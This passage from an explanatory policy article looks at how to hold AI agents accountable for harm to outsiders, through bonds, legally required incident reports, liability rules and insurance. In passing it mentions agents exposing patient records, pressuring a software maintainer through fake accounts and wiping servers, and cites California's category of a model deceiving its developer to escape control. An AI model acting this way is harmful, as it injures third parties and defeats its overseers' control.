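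The last two rows assume that clients leave an agent once a claim against it is proven. If they don't mind what happened to the clinic, the agent risks only its deposit, which would have to exceed 500 dollars. If access to the agent's logs raised the chance of proof to 50%, the original 200 dollars would be enough even with indifferent clients. Making harm easier to prove can therefore be as effective as a larger deposit, without tying up the honest agent's money.

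Current proposals mostly compensate clients. In the *ERC-8004* thread, a two-person team presented AgentBond, which runs on a test network and gives an agent's bond to its client if the agent fails. In a dispute, three reviewers compare the client's request with the agent's script and the work it delivered, and two of them can decide the outcome. The reviewers would presumably find nothing wrong with an accurate market report, even if the agent's work harmed a third party.

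A system that let third parties claim against the deposit would also have to decide whom to pay first when the deposit can't cover every claim, and how to deter false claims. It still wouldn't help the people along the stream who lost a cent each, because none of them would bother to claim.

### Incident reports that the law requires

Governments have begun to require AI reports that don't depend on clients' opinions. The main American laws apply to companies that develop the most powerful models.

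| Law | Who must act | What it requires | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
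| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Undergo an independent audit every year | Law from the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that provide the systems | Report a serious incident within 15 days, a death within 10, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 | Originally August 2026; the EU has moved to delay most high-risk rules to December 2027 |

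The New York figures come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a report by the news site The Paypers, and the Illinois dates come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

California lets both developers and members of the public report critical safety incidents, so an outsider can file a report without a receipt, a wallet or a bond. But few harms would qualify. The law covers deaths and injuries that result from loss of control over a model or from unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely.

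An agent that cost 1,000 businesses $10,000 each would do $10 million of damage, or 1% of the catastrophic threshold. The Medicare breach also seems to fall short of the threshold, since nobody reported an injury. So does the attempt to pressure a software maintainer through fake accounts. The law also doesn't cover any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable it is.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes serious harm to one person's health, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that exposed a clinic's patient records might well meet it. A business client that uses a high-risk system must also report any serious incident it discovers. But high-risk uses are those such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that sets a shop's prices or researches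 medical spending would usually not count as high-risk.

Since August 2025, EU law has separately required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This could cover harm caused by an ordinary agent if the agent runs on one of those models and the harm is serious enough.

US rules for driverless cars go much further, covering many minor crashes too. Regulators can require this partly because a crash is easy to define and the company knows which cars it runs. A comparable rule for agents might cover any unauthorised access to someone else's computer, whatever the damage, and require the company to tell the owner.

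Incident reports also won't help clients choose an agent. California keeps them out of its public records and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Regulators could act on a report, but a client couldn't look up which model caused the incident.

Illinois's audits could uncover problems that nobody has reported. But an auditor who visits a developer once a year can't examine what each client's agent did to other people. How well the audits work will also depend on who chooses and pays the auditor.

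### Liability and insurance

Someone harmed by an agent can sometimes sue, and a successful claim costs the defendant money even if every client is happy. In most places, the person harmed would have to show who was responsible and that the responsible party had been careless, which is difficult without the agent's logs.

The EU's new product liability rules make it easier for some victims to claim compensation. They cover products put on sale after 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI, as a product. Anyone injured by a defective product can claim against its maker without proving carelessness, even if they never bought it, and a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The rules also cover damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. But they don't cover purely financial losses, so a shopper overcharged by a pricing agent would have to claim under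 a different law. Companies and public bodies can't claim under the rules either, which excludes the agency that runs Australia's Medicare portal.

Where clients or developers are liable for harm to outsiders, their insurers have a reason to care about it. An insurer could charge more for an agent that keeps causing claims, much as some insurers gave discounts to truck fleets with "How's My Driving?" stickers. Insurers need claims data to do this, and they have it for Waymo's cars, but there is little public data on claims against AI agents. Some insurers may avoid the risk instead. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If a small firm with that exclusion uses an agent that wipes a stranger's server, the stranger can collect only what the firm itself can pay.
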